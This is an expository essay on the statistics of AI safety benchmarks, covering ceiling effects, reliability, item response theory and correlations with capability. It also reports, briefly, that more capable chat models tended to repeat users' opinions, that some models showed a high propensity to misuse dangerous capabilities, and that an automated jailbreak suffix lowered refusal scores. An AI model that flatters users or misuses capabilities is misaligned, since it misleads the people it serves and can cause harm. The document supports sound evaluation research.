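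The strict rule also makes the results more sensitive to judges' mistakes. If each judge independently withheld the top rating from 2% of perfectly safe responses, a flawless model would pass only 96% of items. On a dataset where 7% of responses fail, more than half of the failures could therefore be judges' mistakes rather than unsafe responses.

### What a ceiling does to reliability

Stewart and colleagues analysed the responses with item response theory, in which the chance of passing an item depends on how far a model's underlying tendency lies above the item's difficulty. The simplest version is

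probability of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(tendency − difficulty))

This gives an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. If all items are equally difficult, raising a model's tendency by one unit increases a 67% pass rate by 18 points, to 85%, but increases a 93% pass rate by only 4 points, to 97%.

Noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly. With 100 independent items and a pass rate of p, the error variance of the score is p × (1 − p) ÷ 100, so the standard deviation of the noise is 4.7 points at a pass rate of 67% and 2.6 points at 93%. The noise therefore shrinks only to about half its size, while the visible difference shrinks to about a quarter. The next example shows how this affects reliability.

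| Items | Pass rate | True spread between models (SD) | Noise (SD) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 10 points | 4.7 points | .82 |
| 100 | 93% | 2 points | 2.6 points | .38 |
| 995 | 93% | 2 points | 0.8 points | .86 |
| 100 | 67% | 2 points | 4.7 points | .15 |

Reliability falls because the true spread between models shrinks, not because the pass rate is high. As the last row shows, with a true spread of 2 points, a test at 67% would be even less reliable than one at 93%. A long test can make up for the smaller spread. HELM's version of AnthropicRedTeam has 995 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page, so it could still rank models that SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 items, cannot. Real items differ in difficulty, which makes these reliabilities somewhat too low, and some are near-duplicates, which makes them too high.

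The assumed spreads are realistic. In the audit, the 48 closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench items on average, and the 33 open models passed 50.7%. That gap alone implies a standard deviation of at least 13 points across the pool. For the other datasets, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. These scores are average graded ratings, or accuracy for BBQ, rather than strict pass rates.

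| Dataset | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | .40 | .98 | 23 points |
| SimpleSafetyTests | .92 | 1.00 | 3.0 points |
| BBQ | .93 | .99 | 2.2 points |
| AnthropicRedTeam | .96 | 1.00 | 1.6 points |
| XSTest | .95 | .99 | 1.3 points |

Most of the spread on SimpleSafetyTests comes from Grok 4, which scored .92. Without it, the standard deviation is 1.3 points. All these standard deviations include noise, so the true spreads are smaller.

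If a trait measured without error has a true correlation of .50 with refusal, the expected observed correlation is .45 on the test with a reliability of .82 and .31 on the test with a reliability of .38. With 25 models, the power to detect the correlation is 63% on the first test and 32% on the second.

A single reliability figure for a whole pool can hide this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the information an item gives about a model's tendency is p × (1 − p), where p is that model's chance of passing. This is .22 at 67%, .065 at 93% and .01 at 99%. A model that passes 99% of items would need about 22 times as many items as one that passes 67% for an equally precise estimate. A dataset can therefore separate weak models from strong ones very well and still give almost no information about how the strong ones rank. A floor, where almost no model misbehaves, has the same effect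 at the other end of the scale.

### Why items at different levels barely correlate

If 50 of 100 models pass item A and 93 pass item B, the correlation between the items can be at most .27. It is highest when all seven models that fail B also fail A, which still leaves 43 models that fail A and pass B. The covariance is then .50 − .50 × .93 = .035, and the standard deviations are .50 and .255, so the correlation is .035 ÷ (.50 × .255) = .27.

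Low correlations between items may therefore mean that the items measure different things, or only that some are much easier than others. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory because it lets researchers estimate the difficulties first and then check whether any structure remains. Difficulty also limits correlations when a study uses a single item as its outcome. A normally distributed trait can correlate at most .53 with an item that 93% of models pass, and at most .80 with an item that half of them pass.

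### High agreement with low reliability

Some researchers check a test's reliability by counting how often two runs agree. When scores are close to the maximum, agreement is high almost regardless of what the judge or the models do.

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 57 treatment plans twice with identical settings. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of rheumatologists had each written 19 plans, one per invented patient. Gemini rated each plan high, medium or low on how well it followed the official guideline, how well the evidence supported it, and how much harm could follow if it was wrong. The two runs agreed on 84% of plans for guideline alignment, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .83, and on 81% for evidence, with an ICC of .77. For risk of harm, they agreed on 88%, the highest of the three, but the ICC was .16.

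The judge had put 52 of the 57 plans in the high-risk category. Two runs that handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree about 84% of the time, so 88% is barely better than luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was .79 for guideline alignment and .16 for risk. The kappa for risk and the ICC are both low because the cases hardly varied.

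Tempest-Walters attributes the low values to the case set, in which every case was serious, and relies on the raw agreement instead. The ICC does not show that the judge is careless. However, a judge that called every case high-risk would have agreed with itself 100% of the time, so the 88% agreement does not show that the judge is good. The .16 is the relevant figure for relating these risk ratings to another variable. A true correlation of .50 would appear as about .20, even if the other variable had no measurement error.

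The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a model has a 93% chance of passing each item, independently on each run, two runs will agree on about 87% of items. So 87% agreement on such a dataset does not show that any item is consistently harder for the model than another.

### One score for several behaviours

Models' scores on HarmBench differ considerably. With 398 usable items and a spread of 13 points, the formula in the worked example gives a reliability of about .97. Stewart and colleagues examined whether the score measures one thing.

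The audit included all three types of HarmBench item: 199 direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 requests placed in a longer scenario ("contextual") and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a random fifth of all responses, fitted statistical models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. They judged the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), where lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would score about .63.

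| What the statistical model allows | Dimensions | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Items differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate models | 1 | .470 |
| Items differ in difficulty only | 1 | .330 |
| Items differ in difficulty, sharpness and a minimum chance of passing | 1 | .322 |
| A separate tendency for standard, contextual and copyright items | 3 | .258 |
| A separate tendency for each of seven subjects | 7 | .255 |

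The .470 overstates how poorly a single dimension predicts. That model includes the difficulty-only model as a special case but predicts worse, which suggests a problem with the fit. It is fairer to compare .322 with .258, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 72% and 77% for the actual outcome. Three dimensions predicted better in all five splits. The data do not show how many dimensions there are, because three and seven predict about equally well.

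A single dimension still predicts responses well. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted the difficulty-only model to the same leaderboard data and tested it on pairs of unseen responses, one pass and one failure. The model gave the pass the higher probability 92% of the time, though some of that accuracy comes simply from differences in item difficulty.

Copyright items account for much of the separation. The tendencies on standard and contextual items correlate at .785, but the tendency on copyright items correlates with them at only .451 and .603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it in training, and much less on whether the model declines harmful requests. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one in every split, but only by .015.

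A mixed score can obscure a trait's relation with one of its components. About half of HarmBench's items are standard, a quarter contextual and a quarter copyright. Suppose that the three component scores vary equally and correlate as the audit estimated, and that some trait correlates at .50 with the copyright component and at zero with the other two. The standard deviation of the total is then .87 times that of a component, and the trait's correlation with the total is .25 × .50 ÷ .87, or .14. With 81 models, a correlation must reach .22 to be significant, so a study of the total score would miss this relation about three times out of four. Opposite relations can also cancel. A trait that correlates at .20 with standard and contextual refusals and at −.40 with copyright would correlate at only .06 with the total. Repeating the test would not reveal either problem, because neither makes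 the total less stable.

HELM's overall average combines HarmBench with four datasets whose scores hardly vary between models. Across the six leading models, the average correlates above .99 with the HarmBench score. If researchers find that a trait is unrelated to the average in a pool like this, they have evidence about how the trait relates to HarmBench scores, but almost none about how it relates to bias or needless refusal.

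The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. If one tendency determines the results, models from the two developers with the same overall tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item. On 13 of the 398 items, their chances of passing differed by more than the limit the researchers had set using simulations. When the researchers matched the models separately within each item type, only one item still exceeded the limit. Mixing the types may therefore have created most of the apparent developer differences. But the researchers matched the models on the same items they were testing, which can also hide real differences.

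These results come from one convenience sample, with 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models in the developer comparison. Many of the 81 models are closely related. Claude Opus 4, for example, appears both with and without extended thinking. The hidden responses therefore often came from models with close variants in the fitted data, and some of the extra structure may reflect similarities between those variants. The researchers also did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original judge, which might produce a different structure.

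### Harder items, finer scores or a wider pool

Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models the HarmBench requests both plain and with a nonsense suffix that an automated attack had generated to overcome refusals. The average score fell from .77 to .58 with the suffix. Among the five models that did best on the plain requests, the standard deviation doubled from 6 to 12 points, so the harder items separated these models better. The ranking also changed, with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo scoring above GPT-4o mini on the plain requests but well below it under attack (.625 and .602 against .765). A study that switches to such items partly measures resistance to one attack, which may relate to a trait differently than ordinary refusal does.

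Hard items also become easy as models improve. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 items from 11 capability benchmarks and found that difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. Under the simple formula above, a gap of two units means a pass rate of 88% even on the hardest items. New items for HELM may have to come from elsewhere, since the software went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation.

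Benchmarks can score responses more finely without adding new items. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to pass/fail rates and ignore severity. Graded ratings preserve the difference between a vague hint and a full recipe. They help little near a ceiling, though, because if both judges give 93% of responses the top rating, the grades can only distinguish among the other 7%. Averaging the ratings also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Statistical models that avoid this assumption need several thresholds for each item. Stewart and colleagues kept to pass/fail partly because 81 related AI models provide little data for estimating those thresholds.

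Adding weaker models to the pool raises reliability by increasing between-model variance. Zhou, Huang and colleagues deliberately included small models such as Gemma 2B and Vicuna 7B because strong models alone would have solved most items. HELM's pool already contains models of this size, but scores on three of its datasets are still close to the maximum.

Widening the pool of models can raise reliability without making the test any better at distinguishing the original models. Suppose 20 models take a 100-item test, and their true pass rates average about 95% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Reliability is .32. Adding five models with pass rates around 80% raises it to about .85, but it is still .32 among the original 20. Almost all the new variance lies between the two groups, which probably also differ in age, size and general capability. Any trait that differs between the groups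 will correlate with the refusal score in the wider pool, even if it is unrelated to refusal within each group.

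## Safety scores and general capability: reading a low correlation

When a benchmark's safety scores correlate weakly with general capability, the benchmark may measure something other than capability, or its scores may be mostly noise. Researchers often hope for this null result because if scores rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

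### The capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed this correlation as a routine check in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the results of 26 open-weight chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They put the results on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They repeated the analysis with 27 base models, which have not had chat training.

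They then scored each safety benchmark so that higher means safer and computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores how far apart their scores are. They called values below .40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at .675 on average. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

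| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | .89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | .33 |
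| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | .29 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | Does not comply with harmful requests | −.18 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Does not comply under attack | −.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion | −.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −.88 |

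About half of the benchmarks correlated strongly and positively with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that a benchmark's description is not a reliable way to predict whether it will. ANLI, a set of questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, and HarmBench's jailbreaks both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but ANLI correlates at .82 with capability. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that new safety benchmarks report the correlation, that designers look for safety properties separate from capability, and that developers claim progress on safety only when it exceeds what greater capability alone would bring.

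A strongly negative correlation also passes this check, because a developer can't raise such a score by making the model more capable. But the benchmark is still related to capability. The correlation of −.67 for sycophancy is as strong as one of +.67, and it means that more capable chat models tended to flatter users more.

### How noise can look like independence

Suppose, as a worked example, that benchmarks A and B both truly correlate at .70 with capability. A reliability of .95 is realistic for the capability score, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives .96 for 12 tests that correlate at .675 on average. If A has a reliability of .90 and B one of .20, attenuation reduces the correlations to

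A: .70 × √(.95 × .90) ≈ .65

B: .70 × √(.95 × .20) ≈ .31

Under the .40 rule, B counts as measuring something distinct from capability and A does not, although both have the same true relationship with capability. B could be a shortened version of A. If A has 400 items, keeping a random 11 of them lowers its reliability from .90 to .20. A designer who wants a low correlation can therefore get one by making the test less reliable.

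With a true correlation of .70, any benchmark with a reliability below about .34 should fall under the .40 line. Below a reliability of about .17, even a benchmark that measures nothing but capability should do so. (These figures use the formula for ordinary correlations, but noise shrinks rank correlations in much the same way.)

The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 26 models. The .29 for CrowS-Pairs has a 95% interval from about −.12 to .61. The upper end is just below the .62 for Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and Ren and colleagues count .62 as high. The real uncertainty is greater because eight of the 26 models belong to a single family, Qwen 1.5.

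### What *Safetywashing* reports about reliability

Ren and colleagues report no reliabilities for the safety benchmarks and do not correct for attenuation. They warn in the introduction that a low correlation is not necessarily evidence about a benchmark's quality. In the methods section, they make the stronger claim that a low correlation indicates that the benchmark measures attributes distinct from general capability. This claim requires evidence that the benchmark measures something stable.

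Most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, and MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models. Yet neither benchmark's correlation with capability is near zero. Among chat models, it is .47 for MoralChoice and −.50 for MACHIAVELLI. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, which can be meaningful even when their scores fall in a narrow range.

Other evidence makes noise a less likely explanation for some of the low correlations. Among base models, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks correlates at −.79 with capability. By the attenuation formula, a correlation this strong requires a reliability of at least about .65 in that pool. Reliability may be lower among chat models, but HarmBench has about 400 items and separated the models on the HELM leaderboard well. More plausibly, the correlation is weak among chat models because developers differ greatly in how much they train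 their models to refuse, and this has little to do with capability.

Discrim-Eval is more doubtful because it compares a model's decisions about, for example, men and women, and differences between two scores are often unreliable. Ren and colleagues used the largest group difference as the bias score, which tends to select the noisiest one. The separate comparisons have correlations with capability from −.43 to .34. The overall correlation of .33 could come from a real but weak relation or from a stronger one weakened by noise, and a split-half reliability would help distinguish them.

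For calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, Ren and colleagues can explain why one measure correlates with capability and another does not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the actual outcome, and it splits into

Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement term

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate, so the score largely follows accuracy. On MMLU, the two correlate at .96 among chat models (with the Brier score reversed so that higher is better). When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration error, the correlation fell to .20. It fell because they removed a component that depends on accuracy, which is much better evidence of a distinct property than a low correlation alone. But the same measure correlated with accuracy at .48 on PIQA, a test of everyday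 physical reasoning, so the .20 on MMLU does not generalize to every benchmark.

Ren and colleagues also considered the slope, which is how many points a safety score changes as capability rises. Random noise in a safety score weakens its correlation with capability but doesn't bias the slope, because the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of capability, and the noise changes neither. In the worked example, A and B would have the same expected slope if their true scores vary equally, although B's estimate would be less precise. Reporting the slope with a confidence interval would therefore help readers recognise a case like B. It would not help with a ceiling, which also flattens the slope.

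### The same correlation in later studies

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of about .10 between safety and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The paper presents this as a critical finding because it implies that making models more capable does not by itself make them safer. With fewer than about 385 models, a correlation of .10 is not significantly different from zero, so it is weak evidence that there is no relation. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability. If they correlate with capability at .62, as Chatbot Arena ratings did in *Safetywashing*, and are related to safety only through capability, a true correlation of .50 between safety and capability would appear as about .31, even with no noise in the safety scores.

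*PropensityBench* has better support for the narrower claim that high capability does not guarantee safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of the highest capability ratings and one of the highest propensities for misuse, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, has a much lower propensity. If such differences hold up when the test is repeated, they show that the claim is true, whatever the overall correlation is.

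The choice of models can matter as much as how many are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −.45 between capability and misalignment in 21 models, so more capable models tended to be less misaligned. In 19 newer models, the correlation was .07, and in all 40 together it was −.16. The interval for the pooled estimate includes the original value, so the data can't show whether the relation has weakened or the first estimate was too strong. Within individual organisations, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −.14.

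*Safety, or Just Capability?* also reports a ceiling effect in a jailbreak test, where 11 of 22 models refused every request. Averaging over three attack templates left no model at the ceiling. A tie among 11 of 22 models lowers the highest possible rank correlation only from 1 to .94, while a tie among 24 of 26 lowers it to .46. But even with 11 models tied, the test can't be used to see how capability relates to safety among those 11, which may be the ones of greatest interest.

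### Eight benchmarks and three tendencies

Researchers can also ask whether safety benchmarks measure different things. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight benchmarks and 192 models, from small open-weight models to commercial ones such as Claude and Gemini. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team collected one response per model and item at temperature 0 and scored it with each benchmark's own judge. They then removed items on which all models had the same result, which left 5,067.

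They used a version of item response theory that adds a discrimination to each item's difficulty:

probability of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(discrimination × (tendency − difficulty)))

Discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty. It also affects the information that an item gives about a model, which becomes

information = discrimination² × p × (1 − p)

where p is again the chance of passing. For a model exactly at the item's difficulty, which has a 50% chance, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1 (1.00 against .25). For a model two units above the difficulty, it gives less (.07 against .10), because the model almost always passes. Sharp items are therefore very useful, but only for models near their difficulty.

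Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one tendency for each model on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying tendencies. Three factors explained 77% of the variance between the 134 models with complete data, compared with 47% for one factor.

- Refusal strictness combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which all reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the opposite end.
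- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a test of borderline health questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report how any of these factors correlates with general capability. The .81 correlation that Ren and colleagues report for TruthfulQA in *Safetywashing* may not apply to truthfulness in this study, because it is for multiple-choice questions and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had models write their answers. When Ren and colleagues also used written answers, the correlation of truthfulness with capability was only .33. It rose to .73 when the score also required the answers to be informative.

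The study's near-zero correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness (.01) is convincing. If the 134 models are treated as independent, the 95% interval for an ordinary correlation of this size runs from about −.16 to .18. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at .89, which would not be expected of two unreliable tests. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at only .52, but even a large correction for attenuation would leave .01 close to zero.

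The third factor is less certain, because refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at .65 and some criteria for choosing the number of factors support two. The researchers also scored only two of the eight benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, by searching responses for fixed phrases. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so its place in a "contextual harm" factor may be partly due to this scoring method.

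Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that measurement error pulls the correlations between benchmarks towards zero, and conclude that their estimates are conservative. That is true of the estimates as evidence that benchmarks have something in common, but the same error makes two tendencies look more distinct than they are. With at least 200 items per benchmark, this effect is probably small.

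### Can ten items replace a benchmark?

An adaptive test updates its estimate of a model's tendency after each response, then chooses the next item that is most informative at that estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this with their recorded responses. They estimated the item properties from a random 75% of the models and tested the method on the rest, repeating this with 20 different splits.

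Adaptive selection helps most when a test is very short. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did (rank correlations of .92 to .94). With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which tried adaptive tests on six safety benchmarks, found that they save the most where items differ widely in discrimination.

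In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory for language models. They wanted to detect small differences between models during development, using capability benchmarks. They trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, differing only in their random starting weights, and measured how much the scores varied between them. They then repeated this with fixed sets of 100 items that other researchers had selected with item response theory, scored in two ways. The table adds a rough calculation of how much scores would vary on 100 random items if the ten models differed only by noise.

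| Benchmark | Items | SD with all items | Expected SD with 100 random items | SD with 100 selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 points | 2.7 points | 1.80, 1.86 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 points | 1.5 points | 1.16, 1.49 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 points | 2.1 points | 2.06, 2.42 points |

The selected items were much noisier than the full benchmarks, but roughly as noisy as expected for any 100 items. Madaan and colleagues therefore showed that careful selection doesn't make up for losing thousands of items, but not that it is worse than random selection, which is the comparison behind the claim about ten items. Their warning still matters when ranking similar models. Among the 14 strongest models, the selected HellaSwag items reversed 15% or 31% of the pairwise comparisons, depending on the scoring method.

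Madaan and colleagues also tested only fixed sets of items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) had the same purpose, following models during training, but selected items adaptively. This reduced the variation from one training step to the next by 52% to 69% compared with random items. Applying item response theory to 500 random items, without adaptive selection, slightly increased the variation. The gain therefore seems to come from matching items to each model, which makes the two studies compatible.

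Another result from Madaan and colleagues suggests that short tests may not keep working as models improve. Items that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the 14 strongest, and some items that every weaker model failed were informative for the strong ones. Discrimination carried over better when they split the models at random. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only random splits, so they have not tested whether their ten items would work for a stronger generation of models. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they acknowledge that future models will need a new calibration.

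Item properties are also estimates. The 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half of the model pool kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical constraints on extreme values raised this to 76%, so part of the top-scoring items' apparent discrimination is still due to chance.

Variation between runs also limits the reliability of short tests. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same online services again, the result changed for a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer but 25% on TruthfulQA, whose judge compares each answer with reference texts. A 25% change rate corresponds to a run-to-run standard deviation in the score of about 1.2 points on TruthfulQA's 817 items, but about 11 points on a ten-item test.

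Whether ten items are enough also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a ten-item test correlates at .93 with the full score in a broad pool. If researchers keep only models whose full scores vary half as much, and the error stays the same, the correlation falls to about .78, or to about .65 if the scores vary a third as much. A short test that works for a survey of 192 models can therefore be too noisy for comparing a few leading ones.

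## What 25 models say about themselves and how they behave

A questionnaire takes even less work than a ten-item benchmark, because nobody has to score the model's behaviour. Researchers who compare models' answers with their behaviour mostly find that the two do not match, but they usually use questionnaires written for people, such as tests of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). These null results could mean that models' self-reports are uninformative, or only that human traits are the wrong thing to ask about. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to separate these explanations by asking about habits that language models have.

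### A questionnaire written for language models

The questionnaire has 300 items. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement about its typical behaviour from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for example "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five scales with 100 items in total:

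- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, engaging and giving structure
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** original, confident and opinionated answers
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

Cronbach's alpha for these scales ranges from .930 to .974. Scores from the first 15 runs correlate at .965 or more with scores from the last 15.

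These figures describe differences between models. Contreras also computed alpha within each model, treating its 30 runs as the respondents. Most of those values scatter around zero because runs of one model differ by little more than chance. Items that rank the 25 models very consistently can therefore be useless for ranking 30 runs of one model.

The deference scale also shows a floor effect. Every model rejects a deferential description of itself, and the scores lie between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale. The models' order is still stable from run to run.

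### How noisy the behaviour ratings are

To see how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each scale, and collected five responses to each request from every model, 2,500 in all. One user wants a realistic scene in which a character obtains a fake driving licence. Another asks how a crocodile differs from an alligator. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five scales, and three judge models rated all 2,500. Each model's human score is the average of 17 to 57 ratings (median 37).

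People often disagreed about single responses, so the averages contain noise too. Contreras estimated how much by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two sets of averages across the 25 models. The Spearman-Brown formula corrected the result for the halved number of ratings. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the estimated reliability is .62 for guardedness (a correlation of about .45 between halves), .50 for boldness, .47 for responsiveness, and .31 for both deference and verbosity.

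Under the attenuation formula, the highest expected correlation with these averages is .78 for guardedness and .55 for deference, even for a questionnaire that captures the rated behaviour perfectly. Noise in the questionnaire hardly affects these limits. Better ratings would raise them, but deference would need about 3.6 times as many comparable ratings per model to be measured as reliably as guardedness.

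The estimates of .31 to .62 probably somewhat overstate how well the ratings capture a model's general behaviour. Contreras split the ratings rather than the responses, and each response has about three ratings. If one of GPT-5.4's seven rated responses happened to be unusually cautious, its ratings could fall into both halves and raise both averages. Chance variation in which responses were sampled would then count as a stable property of the model, as it does in a retest with the same refusal requests. Splitting by response would be stricter because it would keep each response's ratings in the same half.

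### Correcting the intervals as well as the estimates

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings is .09 (95% interval −.07 to .18). The noise ceilings average about .65, so the upper limit corresponds to a true average correlation of about .28. The results for each scale matter more, because an average over five scales can be low even if one of them has a strong correlation.

The corrected correlations in the table are the ones Contreras reports. The corrected intervals are a worked example that treats the reliabilities as known and divides both ends of each interval by the same number as the estimate. For guardedness, the corrected upper limit is .16 ÷ √(.975 × .62), or .21, where .975 is the questionnaire's stability across runs.

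| Scale | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval | Reliability of ratings | Corrected correlation | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.49 to .16 | .62 | −.18 | −.63 to .21 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.54 to .23 | .31 | −.18 | −.99 to .42 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | −.21 to .46 | .47 | .26 | −.31 to .67 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.33 to .47 | .50 | .14 | −.47 to .67 |
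| Verbosity | .40 | −.18 to .70 | .31 | .71 | −.32 to 1.26 |

(With Cronbach's alpha in place of stability across runs, the upper limits for responsiveness and boldness become .68 and .69.)

Contreras concludes from the corrected correlations that noisy ratings do not explain the null results for four of the five scales. The intervals support this much better for guardedness than for the others. If these figures are right, models that describe themselves as more guarded are rated at most slightly more guarded. For responsiveness and boldness, the data are compatible with a true correlation of .67, which would make the questionnaire quite useful. The upper limit for deference falls in between, at .42, but its interval is wide enough to include an almost perfect inverse correlation.

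Guardedness has a wide interval on the negative side too. A true correlation of −.63 would mean that models describing themselves as cautious tend to be the less cautious ones, and the data do not exclude it. What they count against is a useful positive relation, which is narrower than a finding of no relation. (An equivalence test would make the comparison with a "useful" size formal.)

The upper limit of .21 for guardedness assumes that the human ratings have a reliability of .62. Human and judge ratings of guardedness correlate at .63, so by the attenuation formula the human ratings must have a reliability of at least about .40 if the two have independent errors. A reliability of .40 would raise the upper limit to .26. Contreras obtained the intervals by resampling the 25 models, which gives an upper limit of .16 before correction, while the usual formula for a correlation gives .27. Both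 changes together raise the corrected limit to about .43, so a strong relation still looks unlikely. This check does not support the reliability of the deference ratings, because human and judge ratings of deference correlate at only .25. If the true reliability of the deference ratings were .15, the upper limit would be .60.

The intervals are much more informative than the absence of significant results. If the true correlation were .50, a study of 25 models with these ratings would detect it about 49% of the time for guardedness and 26% of the time for deference. The models are also not fully independent, since three are from Anthropic, three from Google and four from OpenAI. Dropping a single developer can change the result for a scale, as happens with verbosity below.

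### What the preregistration covered

Contreras preregistered the study, but not the analyses that test whether noise explains the nulls. The split-half reliability of the ratings and the correction for attenuation were added after the first results. So were the measures computed from the text, the statistical comparison of people with judges, the checks that drop one developer at a time, and the recalculation of the questionnaire's reliability on the second half of the runs. The paper labels all of these exploratory. The preregistered plan also included a second session to measure stability. Contreras instead split the existing 30 runs, all collected within about a week, so the .965 doesn't measure change over months.

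An error in an earlier version shows that internal reliability does not guarantee correct results. To compare the scales with behaviour, that version averaged each scale's items without first reversing those keyed in the opposite direction. The faulty guardedness score correlated at −.42 with the correct one, and its positive correlation with behaviour disappeared after the correction. The reliability coefficients did not reveal the error because Contreras had computed them on correctly reversed items.

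### Reliable scores, uncertain meaning

A questionnaire is valid if its scores measure what people use them to measure. A score can be perfectly reliable and still predict nothing of interest, and the self-report scales come close to this. Noise in the answers can't explain the low correlations, so at least for guardedness, the questionnaire must consistently measure something other than what the raters saw.

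The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. When Contreras compared the rated statements with the situations that offer four responses, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (r = −.067 on average), even where they covered the same habits. Each scale's reliability therefore holds only within its own format. Researchers who treat the two formats as interchangeable would have to conclude that self-report in general has almost no reliability here.

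The behaviour ratings may have a validity problem of their own. For guardedness, people judged whether the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked" on all 20 requests. They could have rated a brief answer about crocodiles as holding back even if the AI wasn't being cautious. The human ratings also correlated negatively (−.42) with a count of refusal phrases. Contreras sets the count aside, interpreting the correlation as evidence that it mostly caught polite redirection, but the correlation also leaves it unclear what the raters were responding to.

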